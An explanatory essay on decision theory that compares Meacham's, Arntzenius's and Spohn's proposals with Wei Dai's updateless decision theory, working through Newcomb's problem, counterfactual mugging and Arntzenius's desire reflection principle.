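# Meacham's, Arntzenius's and Spohn's decision rules compared with updateless decision theory

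## The decision problems and standard rules behind the three proposals

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. On the standard account, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use when an act is a sign of a good outcome but does not help cause it. This disagreement led to two rival rules, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and to a set of cases in which one or both rules lead agents to bad results that they could foresee.

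Between 2007 and 2012, three philosophers each proposed a change to the standard rules. Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) described a rule under which agents follow the strategy that looks best by their initial beliefs. Frank Arntzenius wanted agents to avoid choices they can foresee regretting. Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem, where nearly all of them take two. Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory (UDT) on an internet forum in 2009. An agent who follows UDT picks a policy for responding to whatever she might observe, and judges it by beliefs she has not updated on her observations.

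### Two ways to suppose an act

An agent's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, which decision theorists represent as a probability. Her utility for a possibility is a number that measures how much she values its coming about. Meacham works with complete possibilities, or worlds, and with a fixed list of acts of which the agent can perform only one. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

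EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w), summed over all worlds w.

The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's utility multiplied by the credence the agent gives that world on the supposition that she performs *a*. The supposition matters because acts can change the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely.

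The two rules differ only in how they fill in the placeholder cr(w : a). EDT uses ordinary conditional credence, cr(w and a) divided by cr(a). The agent discards every world in which she does not perform the act and scales up her credences in the rest so that they sum to 1. In effect, she asks what she would expect if she learned that she had done *a*.

In Meacham's formulation, CDT weights outcomes by the agent's credence *imaged* on the act. Worlds where she performs *a* keep their credence, and the credence in each other world moves to the nearest world or worlds where she does perform it, meaning those that differ from it as little as the change of act allows. The idea of a nearest world comes from Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account of sentences of the form "if A were the case, B would be". In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Stalnaker suggested using such conditionals to calculate expected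 utility. Lewis and Brian Skyrms later formulated versions of CDT that include the causal facts in the description of the states. All these versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. The agent knows all of this.

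| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, and let utility equal dollars. An EDT agent computes:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
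- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box, and she would do so even with a far less accurate predictor. According to Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, she one-boxes exactly when her credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so a predictor who is right 50.1 per cent of the time is accurate enough.

Suppose the CDT agent is undecided and gives each choice a credence of one half. She then has credence 0.495 in taking one box and finding it full, 0.495 in taking both and finding the opaque one empty, and 0.005 in each of the two worlds where the predictor is wrong. To image on taking one box, she moves the credence of each two-box world to the nearest one-box world. The money is already either there or not, so the nearest world is the one with the same contents. The 0.005 from "both, full" joins the 0.495 in "one, full",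 and the 0.495 from "both, empty" joins the 0.005 in "one, empty". A full box is then as likely as an empty one, so one-boxing has an expected value of $500,000. Imaging on taking both boxes also gives even odds, so two-boxing has an expected value of $501,000.

If she had started out 90 per cent sure of taking one box, her credence that the box was full would have been 0.892, and the expected payoffs would have been $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing. The difference is $1,000 whatever her credence, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns of the table. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

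The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues for the causal side by imagining a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much as you can. She will signal "take both" whether she saw a million or nothing. You therefore know her advice without receiving it, and according to EDT, you should go against it.

The same chapter describes a medical case that causes more trouble for EDT. In this case, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking without cancer has utility 1, neither has 0, both together have −9, and cancer without smoking has −10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Her evidential expected utilities are therefore −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so she abstains, although smoking would leave her one unit better off whether or not she has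 the gene. Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence": the agent can feel the desire, which is already evidence that she has the gene, so acting on it gives her no further evidence. If the defence works, the smoking case is not a counterexample to EDT. It is less clear what feeling would play the same role in Newcomb's problem.

### The same game with transparent boxes

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper first set out the contrast between CDT and EDT in print, also described a variant of Newcomb's problem. As Meacham describes it, the predictor works as before, but both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses.

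Here both rules lead to taking both boxes. The EDT agent favored one-boxing in the original game because it was evidence about contents she could not see, but now she can see them. If she sees a million, her credence that it is there is 1, and conditioning on either choice leaves it at 1, so she compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for two-boxing. If she sees an empty box, she compares $0 with $1,000. The CDT agent never relied on that evidence, and she still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes.

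The predictor can work this out, so both kinds of agent usually find the large box empty and get $1,000. Someone who takes only the large box no matter what she sees will usually find it full. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, this policy yields $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for always taking both boxes. But one time in a hundred, someone following it sees that the large box is empty, still leaves the visible $1,000 behind, and gets nothing.

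An agent who would take both boxes if they saw the million in the large one, but only the large box if they saw it was empty, makes every prediction false. Meacham's version of the game excludes such agents.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers in the original game taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both sides agree that one-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Meacham treats such a difference as a prima facie reason to prefer the rule whose followers end up wealthier.

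The standard reply comes from Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis adopted it. Two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took all the money available. The predictor had reserved the million for people who would choose irrationally, and when a predictor does that, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". The textbook chapter borrows a comparison from Adam Bales. Suppose there are two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a thousand if you are dark and a million if you are blonde. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but it doesn't follow that dark-haired people who pressed "dark" pressed the wrong button.

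Lewis wanted one-boxers to have to grant this reply, but concluded with regret that they didn't have to. He imagines that the predictor instead announces a million for whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Once the subject believes the announcement, the rewarded choice is strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard. The new game is therefore impossible, because the same choice would have to be both rational and irrational by that standard. So a one-boxer can consistently deny that a predictor could reward irrationality in a way the chooser foresees. Lewis called the result a standoff. Meacham is harsher, saying the reply shows only that CDT is consistent.

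Yudkowsky and Soares object to it on different grounds. They grant that some games are rigged, such as one that pays only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects, however the person reasons, and anybody can perform that act. This weakens the comparison with hair colour, since nobody picks their hair colour by deliberating. A two-boxer will still point out that by the time she deliberates, she has no more control over the contents of the box than over her hair colour.

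In the transparent game, EDT agents end up poor too, and they can predict it. Lewis's proof does not help them, because it concerns what an agent can be sure of *at the time of choice*. The EDT agent expects one-boxers to do better before she looks, but no longer expects this once she has looked. If the taunt counts against CDT in the first game, it seems to count against both rules in the transparent game.

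### Acts and plans

The thing being assessed changes between those two moments. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) explains this by asking what an experimenter would vary. If the experimenter holds the contents of the boxes fixed and varies the act, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision rule that people follow and lets the predictor respond to it, the people whose rule has them take one box earn about $1 million. In Greene's view, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mostly about which of these to vary, and the choice between causal and evidential expected utility is a distraction. Causal decision theorists can partly agree. They can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

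Whether a good plan gives its owner a reason to act on it later is an older question that arises even without predictors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of Ulysses to distinguish several ways of handling a series of choices. Ulysses would most like to sail past the sirens unrestrained, hear them, and go home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A *naive* Ulysses sails unrestrained, as though every plan were open to him, and stays on the island for the rest of his life. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards. He predicts what he will prefer at each later point, rules out any plan he would abandon, and picks the best of the rest, which for Ulysses means having the crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even when a different act would later suit him better.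 Ulysses is a poor candidate for resolute choice because the song changes what he wants.

Edward McClennen (1990) defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses at length, shows what is at stake. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money whether or not you drink. A sophisticated chooser foresees that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, so she cannot form the intention and gets nothing. A resolute chooser forms it, collects the million and drinks. McClennen and David Gauthier, who also defends this view, hold that she is rational to drink. They argue that acting rationally means following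 the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, and that a habit of re-deciding at every step serves them badly here. Many philosophers find it absurd to drink a toxin for money one already has.

The transparent-box problem has the same structure. A sophisticated agent who hears about the game in advance knows that she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so she would not carry out a plan to take only one. If she could commit irrevocably beforehand to taking one box, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do so. A resolute agent gets the same benefit without paying, because she would carry out the plan.

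The main objection is that resolute choice may not make sense as choice. If an agent prefers, all things considered, to take the extra $1,000, it is hard to say what it would mean for her to choose against that preference to follow an earlier plan. If she cares about keeping to her plans, that concern belongs in her utilities, and an ordinary maximiser would already take account of it. Meacham also points out that proposals like McClennen's depend on the agent's having planned or committed herself at some earlier time, so they don't help someone who first learns of the game when the two transparent boxes are already in front of her.

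## How updateless decision theory chooses

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a problem called *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She had never heard of the game before the toss, so she had no chance to plan or commit herself, and she will not meet Omega again.

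| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once she knows the coin came up tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. CDT and EDT both use her current credences, so she refuses under either rule.

An agent who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract that fines her $1,000 for refusing to pay, but this agent learns of it too late. On one reading of quantum physics, the universe splits into many branches. Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all of them, so the agent can't tell herself that another version of her is collecting the $10,000.

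This makes the mugging a harder case than the transparent boxes. A one-boxer's policy usually benefits her in the situation she is actually in, whereas anyone whom Omega asks for money in the mugging has already missed the prize. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* entry calls it a "mixed-upside" case, meaning that the benefit goes to other possible selves.

### Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai proposed a general way of choosing that leads the agent to pay. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on the same forum in August 2009, he asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S takes an input X, a string that records everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y, the decision. Dai wants to know what S should be, so "run S" does not answer the question of how to decide.

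Dai starts with the consequences a choice has within mathematics, which he calls its logical consequences. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that runs S on X as a step gets Y at that step, and the rest of its run follows from that. The same is true of a program that uses a different routine, S′, which always gives the same output as S. No signal passes between S and S′, but whatever determines the output of one determines the output of the other. Dai extends this to the physical universe by treating it as a very large program that runs S somewhere inside it.

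The agent doesn't know which universe she lives in, so Dai gives her a list of world programs that she cares about. An execution history is a full record of what happens when one of these programs runs. Her utility function assigns a number to each list E of histories, one history for each program. She also has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each list is if S returns a given output. She needs estimates because she can't work out everything that follows from a computation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

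EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all lists of histories E.

The mathematical intuition, M(X, Y, E), is the probability of E if the algorithm were to return Y on receiving X. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai's agent uses the input X in this formula only to fix which of the algorithm's outputs she is considering, not as evidence about which world she is in. A Bayesian agent would condition on X and discard every world that conflicts with it, whereas Dai's agent keeps all the worlds in the sum at their original weights. She can still ignore the worlds that never feed X to S and don't depend on what S would do with it, because they add the same amount to every option's total.

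In the mugging, she can't ignore the heads world, because Omega decides whether to pay her there by working out what S returns on the input "tails". When she hears "tails" and considers paying, she counts a loss of $100 in the tails world and a gain of $10,000 in the heads world, each with a weight of one half. Omega's predictions need not be perfect. Under the prior, paying costs her $50 on average, and each percentage point that it adds to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth another $50, so she should pay if it adds more than one point. If Omega is right 51 per cent of the time about payers and refusers alike, paying adds two points, and she should pay.

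Despite the name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. She earns a logarithmic score, which is higher when she gave more probability to the colour drawn. Her input is the list of colours so far. Suppose the list is just "red". Her answer to this input affects her score only in sequences that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The answer with the best average score over all sequences is therefore 4/9, which is also what a Bayesian gets by updating.

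For a single agent whom nobody copies, the two methods agree whenever her output on an input matters only in worlds where she receives that input. They disagree about the mugging because what she would do on tails affects what she gets on heads.

### From single outputs to whole mappings

Dai's first version, UDT1, has the agent wait for an input and then find the best output for it. In February 2010 he found a case where, contrary to his earlier assumption, this does not produce the best overall strategy. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy picks option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one.

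Copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 will do if S returns A on the input "1". If she concludes that copy 2 would also pick A, then by symmetry copy 2 would pick B if copy 1 did, so she expects to win nothing whichever she picks. If she concludes that copy 2 would pick the opposite, A and B both seem to earn $10, so she might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they both get nothing.

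In Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent puts her input aside and first compares all the mappings from inputs to outputs.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie. Both copies search in the same order and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same mapping, say A on "1" and B on "2". Only then does each copy look at her number and return the matching output. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a whole mapping f in place of an input and an output:

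EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all lists of histories E.

The agent can do this calculation before she receives any input, and she never has to repeat it.

The same trouble can arise without a tie. In a related game, an experimenter tells each of two players, in separate rooms, which of two buttons to press. The instructions may be the same or different. Each player gets $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is plainly best. But a UDT1 player who relies only on what she can prove, and who hears "press 1", can't prove what obeying would earn her, because that may depend on what a player who hears "press 2" would do. A UDT1.1 player can prove that the mapping "obey whatever you hear" earns $500.

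The correction works smoothly only when all the agents run the same program and have the same preferences. Dai thought the copying game suggested that logical links alone might never lead agents with different aims to a fair outcome.

### Three separable components

UDT1.1 combines three ideas that a theorist can accept or reject one at a time:

- *Strategy evaluation.* The agent ranks complete strategies, and an act is right because it belongs to the best one.
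- *Fixed prior.* She ranks them by credences that she has not updated on her observations.
- *Logical dependence.* She treats her choice as settling what her computation returns everywhere it runs, including in copies of her and in a predictor's model of her.

UDT1 uses a fixed prior and logical dependence but does not evaluate full strategies. A newcomer to the forum argued in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) that the theory's simple lesson about how to approach decision problems is easy to separate from the rest of the theory, and was getting lost in the discussion of AI.

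An agent can evaluate strategies from a fixed prior without making any claims about computation. In updateless EDT, she conditions her prior on the claim that she follows a certain strategy, does the same for every other strategy, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. In the mugging, she expects about $4,950 conditional on being a payer and about nothing conditional on being a refuser, so she pays.

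Updateless CDT uses imaging where updateless EDT uses conditioning. Under updateless CDT, whether the agent pays depends on when she supposes the strategy starts. If she supposes that she had it before Omega made its prediction, then having it helped cause the prediction, and she pays. If she supposes only that she follows it from now on, the prediction doesn't change, and she gains nothing by paying.

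Logical dependence matters when two agents run the same algorithm and neither affects the other. Updateless CDT treats the other agent's act as fixed unless some cause connects it to the strategy. Updateless EDT usually captures the connection as a correlation, but it can also count correlations unrelated to the agent's computation, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the gene case.

A decision theory can also use logical dependence without the fixed prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky outlined such a theory, timeless decision theory, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, six days after Dai's post. The agent chooses as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she runs, but she still updates on what she sees, so she has no reason to pay in the mugging.

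Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in their 2017 paper, grew out of both. Its central idea is logical dependence. The agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best results, given everything that computes that function. She also keeps considering worlds that her observations contradict. When she sees a million dollars in a transparent box, she reasons that if her function returned "take both", the box would probably be empty, so she takes only that box. The formula in the paper ranks single outputs for a given input, as UDT1 does. Many writers on LessWrong use "FDT" as an umbrella term for UDT and its relatives, while others read it as closer to timeless decision theory. On the second reading, an agent who follows FDT does not pay in the mugging.

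### If the computation returned something else

A UDT agent relies on claims such as "if S returned 'pay' on this input, Omega would have predicted payment". S is a fixed program, so its output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If S in fact returns "refuse", supposing that it returns "pay" is like supposing that 7 is even. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, and no theory of them is generally accepted.

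Imaging does not help, because no world makes a mathematical falsehood true. Ordinary logic does not help either, because in it anything follows from a contradiction. An agent who had proved that S returns "refuse" could also prove that if S returned "pay" she would be a billionaire, and that if it did she would be ruined. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper, objects that the agent has to suppose something mathematically false and that the theory gives her no way to work out what would then be true.

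Dai assigned this job to the mathematical intuition and said he did not know how it should work. McAllister's formulas leave the same gap. They require only that M return probabilities that add up to 1, so they describe a family of agents, including some who see no link between their choice and Omega's prediction and therefore refuse. A UDT1 agent could even win the copying game if its M had the right pattern of choices built in from the start. Much of what people credit to UDT therefore depends on M, which nobody has specified.

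It is also unclear how far logical dependence extends. An exact copy of S returns whatever S returns, but it is harder to say what S's output implies about a person who reasons much as the agent does without running the same program, or about a predictor who relies on a rough psychological profile.

### Which prior?

The description of the mugging supplies a prior, since the coin is fair. Outside such puzzles, the agent has to supply her own. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose her prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) dollars, and refusing is worth 10,000 × *p* dollars, so she should pay only if *p* is below about 0.33. With a fixed prior, she has to apply this test to her original *p* even when Omega is standing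 in front of her and she knows that No-mega never came.

Applying the theory also requires deciding how much mathematics the prior contains. Omega could check whether some distant digit of pi is even instead of tossing a coin. If the prior assigns equal probability to even and odd, paying still has an expected value of $4,950. If the prior already includes the digit, the world in which Omega hands out money has probability zero, and the agent refuses to pay.

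In Dai's formulation, the prior may represent preferences rather than beliefs. He begins with an agent's preferences over lists of histories. Probabilities over world programs are one way to represent those preferences, if what she wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. He also suggests that by default she should care about every mathematical structure, since she can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that all of them physically exist. On that view, a weight of one half on the heads world could measure how much she cares about it. The choice of prior would then be partly a choice of values, so evidence could not settle it.

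A fixed prior also limits learning. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, says that UDT works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability, but that in some senses UDT does not learn. The agent with the urn responds sensibly to each draw because her prior describes the urn correctly. If her prior had given urns of that kind almost no weight, no sequence of draws would have changed the weights she uses to judge strategies. "Open-minded" versions of the theory let some probabilities change without a full update on the evidence.

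### The case for UDT in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work concerns stability. An agent who does what her prior recommends has no motive to change herself, at least in simple cases, whereas CDT and EDT agents would pay to be bound before the transparent-box game. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, which they call "tiling". Earlier work studied agents who had to prove that their actions would meet some standard, and it ran into Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Agents who reason with probabilities avoid that obstacle, and Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. Stability is an advantage over CDT and EDT, although a stable agent can still have a bad prior.

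A more philosophical defence depends on what a decision problem is. If we think of it as a request for advice from someone with certain beliefs, then good advice to a person who knows that the coin came up tails is to keep her $100. If we think of it as a test of decision procedures, much like Greene's experiment in which the rule varies, then the test includes both results of the toss, and the procedure that pays does better. The philosopher William MacAskill and others conclude that UDT and its rivals are answers to different questions, one about policies and the other about acts.

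Defenders of the design view can reject this compromise by arguing that an agent's decisions normally serve a common purpose. If she refuses to pay on tails, she defeats what she wanted before the toss. A drawback of this defence is that the agent must supply the prior herself, whereas CDT and EDT need only her present beliefs and, for CDT, some causal information. The defence also allows an agent who cares only about the actual world, whichever it turns out to be, to refuse without working against herself, because the coin's landing tails bears on what she values. That is a large concession, since many people who would keep the $100 would describe themselves this way.

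Another argument for UDT uses a version of the game in which the same person gains on either result. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. Someone who would pay on both results is certain to end up $9,900 ahead, and someone who would refuse on both gets nothing. This supports UDT less than it seems to, because an EDT agent who updates can pay here too. Her paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails.

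*Decision theory and metaphysics*, a recent series of essays on LessWrong, begins with an argument about commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should commit to a good policy if she can do so before a predictor examines her. So she should commit now, in general terms, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, even in situations she has not foreseen. From then on she acts much as UDT recommends. The argument doesn't require each act to be rational at the time she performs it.

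Updateless decision theory can still prescribe terrible acts. In a case that MacAskill devised against FDT, an agent must take one of two boxes left by a predictor who died long ago. She can see a bomb in the left box that will kill her if she takes it. The right box is safe but has a small cost. The predictor put the bomb there only if he expected her to take the right box, and he errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to her prior, a policy of taking the left box even when she sees a bomb carries a minute risk of death and avoids a cost she would otherwise almost certainly pay. Unless she values her life at more than about a trillion trillion times that cost, she would have committed to this policy, which has her take the left box and die.

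Commitment also doesn't cover an agent who never had time to make one. Suppose a near-perfect predictor blackmails an agent the moment she comes into existence, and would not have done so if it had expected her to refuse. According to the series, refusing makes sense for her only given some metaphysical claim, such as that worlds without the blackmail are as real as hers, or that she may exist only as an abstract computation. The series also argues that the metaphysics is true. Other defenders of FDT deny that they need any metaphysical claim, since CDT agents also compare acts they will never perform, and nobody thinks this commits them to other realities. An agent can indeed suppose something without believing it, but the newly created agent knows that the blackmail has happened, and she still needs a reason to give weight to worlds where it did not.

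## Arntzenius's requirement that expected information should not reverse a preference

An updateless agent sticks to a good plan whatever she observes, because she keeps judging her acts by the credences she had before the observation. In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2007) is also troubled by conflicts between earlier and later preferences, but he resolves them in the opposite way. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting what she decides. In the first half of the paper, he uses regret that comes from learning something new to argue against EDT. The second half concerns regret that sets in as soon as one has decided.

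### From beliefs to desires

Bas van Fraassen had proposed a principle about beliefs that Arntzenius calls Belief Reflection. An agent's credence in a claim X at one time should equal her present expectation of her credence in X at any later time:

cr₁(X) = E₁[cr₂(X)]

E₁ is the average of the credences the agent might come to have, each weighted by how likely she now thinks she is to have it. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and is about to read a forecast, which she thinks is equally likely to raise her confidence to 90 per cent or lower it to 30. The average is 60, so she satisfies the principle. If the average were 80, she should already be more confident of rain.

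Desire Reflection applies the same idea to how desirable she finds something, all things considered:

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

The principle allows an agent to prefer bananas today while knowing that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she violates it if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch and knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. Some philosophers doubt that strengths of desire at different times can be compared at all, so Arntzenius requires only that the equation hold under some permissible way of assigning numbers to those strengths.

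An agent who violates Desire Reflection risks losing money. Suppose a stand outside your door gives you orange juice every morning unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow, and you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change back. You spend 20 cents and drink the juice you would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and decline the first switch. He still finds the pattern worrying, much as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is worrying even in someone careful enough never to trade on those preferences.

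Arntzenius's case against EDT requires only a weaker principle, *Weak Desire Reflection*, under which an agent should not come to violate Desire Reflection merely by conditioning on new evidence. Evidence may change how good an act looks to her, but she should not be able to predict whether its value will rise or fall on average.

Arntzenius supports the weak principle by comparing your future self to a friend who gives you advice. The friend starts with the same credences and utilities as you, then learns something that he is not allowed to tell you. He may only advise you how to act. Arntzenius says that surely you should follow his advice. Your future self is such a friend if she has learned more and has not changed in any other way. So if you already know which act she will favour, you should favour it now.

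### Mary and the two boxes

Arntzenius tests EDT on a small version of Newcomb's problem. Mary may take only box A or both A and B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if the predictor expected her to take only A, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Mary thinks he is 90 per cent reliable, whichever choice she makes. According to EDT, taking only A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

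Now suppose Mary types her choice into a computer, and someone shows her what is in the boxes before the game-master carries out her instruction. By then she is no longer quite certain what she typed, so she still gives some credence to each choice, and EDT can assign a value to both.

| | Before she looks | If she sees $0 in A | If she sees $10 in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only A | 9 | 0 | 10 |
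| Take both | 2 | 1 | 11 |

While she is typing, taking only A looks better by 7, but she knows that, whatever she sees, taking both will look better by 1. Her preference is certain to reverse, so she violates Weak Desire Reflection.

Arntzenius included the typing because EDT and CDT recommend the same act to anyone who sees the contents before choosing, and he wanted a case where they recommend different acts. As a result, Mary evaluates an act she has already performed, and one might object that expected utilities of past acts make no sense. Arntzenius replies that she still has all the credences and utilities needed to calculate them. He also suggests a version in which Mary shares a bank account with a woman called Rosie, isn't sure what Rosie chose, and sees the contents of Rosie's boxes.

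### Why EDT fails the test and CDT passes

EDT relies on conditional credences, but Belief Reflection applies only to unconditional ones. Suppose Mary thinks she is equally likely to make either choice. Her credence that box A holds $10 is then 0.5. Her credence that it does, conditional on taking only A, is 0.9, but once she looks, that conditional credence will be either 1 or 0. She thinks these are equally likely, so she expects it to average 0.5. She therefore expects the later value of taking only A to average 5 and that of taking both to average 6.

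In general, if *I* stands for the pieces of information she might receive, her present conditional credence in an outcome O given an act *a* is

cr(O | a) = Σ cr(I | a) · cr(O | a and I),

while the average she expects it to have later is

Σ cr(I) · cr(O | a and I).

The formulas differ only in their weights. The present credence weights each piece of information by how likely it is *given the act*, and the expected later credence weights it by how likely it is overall. The formulas agree if the act is no evidence about what Mary will learn. In her case the act is strong evidence, because people who take only A usually find money in it.

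For CDT, Arntzenius uses Lewis's formulation. The agent lists the causal situations K that she might be in, where each K settles how the outcomes depend on her acts. She works out the expected utility of an act within each situation and then averages over the situations:

CU(a) = Σ cr(K) · EU_K(a)

Mary's causal situations are "$0 in A" and "$10 in A". If her credence in each is one half, taking only A is worth 5 and taking both is worth 6. Looking in the box changes only her unconditional credences in the two situations, and by Belief Reflection she cannot expect those to rise or fall. So the values she expects to assign after looking are also 5 and 6. She always prefers taking both, which is worth exactly 1 more than taking only A.

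This works only if the causal situations are specific enough. If Mary put every possibility into a single causal situation, CU would reduce to EDT's formula, and she would get 9 and 2 again, and the same reversal. Arntzenius concludes that a causal situation and an act should together determine the outcome. If the world is partly governed by chance, they need only determine the chance of each outcome, provided that the agent's information concerns only what happened before the act. The version of CDT that uses imaging satisfies Arntzenius's requirement under a similar condition, which is that learning something must not change the agent's view of which worlds are nearest to which.

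An agent can meet this standard and still choose very badly, as Arntzenius shows with an example. Harry is 90 per cent sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox, and he must bet on one of the teams. Backing the Yankees wins him $1 or loses him $2. Backing the Red Sox wins him $2 or loses him $1. If his situations are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet is worth −$0.70. But if he uses "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" instead, backing the Red Sox is better by $1 in each situation, so it has the higher expected value whatever his credences are. Each of these situations, together with his choice of bet, determines how much money he gets, so Harry satisfies Weak Desire Reflection even though he loses an average of 70 cents a game.

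"I win my bet" is unsuitable as a situation because its likelihood depends on which bet Harry takes. Arntzenius therefore adds that an agent should normally choose situations that she expects to be uncorrelated with her acts. He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where he treats the contents of the box as the right situations even though they are correlated with the choice. His reason is that an agent in that problem can't both value acts as EDT does and satisfy Weak Desire Reflection. His requirement therefore makes a difference only in the disputed cases, and anyone who already favours one-boxing can take the exception as a reason to doubt the requirement.

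### When an announcement makes EDT lose money

Arntzenius also uses the two bets to answer the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" Mary, who follows EDT, bets on a long series of games between the two teams. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose it.

| | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
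| Back the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Back the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

Once Mary conditions on an announcement, she compares the two bets in that announcement's column, and the Red Sox bet is $1 better whichever announcement she hears. So she bets on the Red Sox every time and loses nine games out of ten. The announcements lead her to reason as Harry did when he used the wrong list of situations. She also violates Weak Desire Reflection, because before each announcement she prefers the Yankees bet but knows that she will soon prefer the Red Sox bet.

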